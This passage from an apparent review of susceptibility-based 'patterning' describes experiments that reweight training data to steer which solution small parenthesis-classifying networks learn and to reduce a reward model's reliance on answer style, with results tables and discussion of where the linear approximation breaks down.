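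Both solutions have zero training loss, so the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. To favour Nested, the researchers wanted data that would lower the LLC of Nested and raise that of Equal-Count. Their response matrix had one row for each solution, with the whole network's loss near that solution as the observable. Let χ_N and χ_E be a sequence's susceptibilities at the two solutions. If the two rows have the same sum of squares, the pseudo-inverse changes the sequence's weight in proportion to

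χ_E − χ_N.

The researchers also assume that the rows are orthogonal, but the algebra does not require it.

To estimate this gap, they computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They averaged the values over the three networks with the highest accuracy on the excluded sequences (about 0.91) and over the three with the lowest (0 to 0.11), then looked at the sequences where the two averages differed most. They found two types:

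- **Almost nested** sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Their susceptibilities were higher in the Nested networks, so more of them should favour Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal** sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and tend to spend more steps with closings ahead than with openings ahead. Their susceptibilities were higher in the Equal-Count networks, so more of them should favour Nested.

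At the almost-equal end, some correctly nested sequences had slightly larger gaps, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in them and used incorrectly nested ones instead.

They then wrote rules to generate more sequences of each type and changed the original training set, which had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. For one new dataset, they replaced 36,600 random incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. The added copies made up about 37% of the incorrect sequences in the first dataset and 70% in the second. These were large changes, since only about 500 of 100,000 randomly generated sequences are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal.

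The researchers trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten shuffles of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Mostly Equal-Count, some Nested |
| Extra almost nested sequences | 0.004 | Equal-Count in all 100 networks |
| Extra almost equal sequences | 0.497 | More Nested than with the original data |

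If every network had followed one rule perfectly, about 31 of the 100 networks would have learned Nested from the original data, and about 50 would have learned it from the data with extra almost equal sequences. These figures are rough because even the best networks in the first stage did not reach an accuracy of 1.

Both changes worked in the predicted direction. In the first, almost nested sequences eliminated the Nested solution, although one might have expected them to teach a network about nesting.

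The researchers measured LLCs on the new datasets in 15 of the existing networks and found that only half of the expected mechanism held. Extra almost nested sequences raised the LLC in Nested networks and barely changed it in Equal-Count networks, as intended. Extra almost equal sequences were expected to raise the LLC in Equal-Count networks, but they lowered it in all the networks. The drop was largest in the Nested networks, so the change still favoured Nested, but for a different reason than expected.

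The researchers suggest that the data change was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility and the change in an LLC can have opposite signs, as they did in the two-pattern model with a pull towards w = 0.

The rule for generating almost equal sequences may also have contributed. It requires that, at every step, closing parentheses have been ahead for at least as many steps as opening ones. Every sequence therefore begins with a closing parenthesis, which breaks the nesting immediately and makes the sequence very easy for a Nested network to reject, even though its counts are only slightly wrong. Almost nested sequences, by contrast, follow the nesting rule until the last two parentheses, so a network has to get the final count right.

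The direction of both results follows from this simple argument, so someone who already knew the two rules might have designed the datasets without susceptibilities. The researchers compared their datasets only with the original one. They could also have repeated random incorrect sequences the same number of times, or chosen sequences by the difference in loss between the two groups of networks. If either method had worked as well, susceptibilities would have done little more than help the researchers notice the relevant sequences.

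### Retraining outside the linear range

The researchers list small models, simple tasks and the computation required among the limitations of these experiments. They also note that the theory assumes infinitesimal changes while practical ones are finite, and say it remains important to find out when the linear approximation fails. They also assume that ordinary training finds the solutions that the posterior favours, but they call this a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it.

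In September 2026, Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet followed the formula more closely in *Patterning in Practice*. They used the exact pseudo-inverse, without ridge regularization, to reweight the training data of a reward model with 9 billion parameters. The data consists of 74,508 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Reward models trained on such data tend to give high scores to long or heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct.

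The observables were losses on RM-Bench, a test in which the model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the Easy part the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard part the incorrect one does, and in the Normal part the styles match. The main target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. Over five training runs, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Original weights | New weights |
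|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| All of RM-Bench | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied less on style, as intended, but was not more accurate overall. The researchers chose the target and the strength partly by looking at both tests, so neither test is a fully independent check.

This study did test a simpler method, which reweighted the pairs using only the lengths of the answers, with weights on a similar scale. It did much worse, raising Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowering RewardBench 2 accuracy much more than the susceptibility-based weights did. This is evidence that the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond length. But the length-based weights overshot the target, so gentler ones might have come closer.

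The weights also helped explain a 44.1-point fall in accuracy on Easy questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The formula had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27. When the researchers set these weights back to 1 and retrained the model, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on Hard questions remained. This is direct evidence that the low weights caused most of the damage.

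The changes were again well outside the linear range. At the strength the researchers used, the formula predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2 and the Hard loss will fall by about 2. For comparison, a model that cannot tell the answers apart has a loss of 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They say the formula supplies a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory.

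The same weights worked about as well on two other sizes of the model, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points at 27 billion. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, so the weights seem to reflect properties of the data that matter to a family of models. The observables were benchmark losses, so the experiment shows control over behaviour but does not test whether patterning can change a chosen component.

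None of these experiments tests whether the formula predicts the size of a response. The percolation experiment also confirmed only the direction of the response. Retraining tests of influence scores, by contrast, compared predicted and actual losses across many subsets of the data. A similar test of patterning would retrain networks at several small strengths, compare the predicted and measured changes in each observable, and increase the strength until they no longer agree. It would need enough training runs to distinguish small effects from differences between random seeds.
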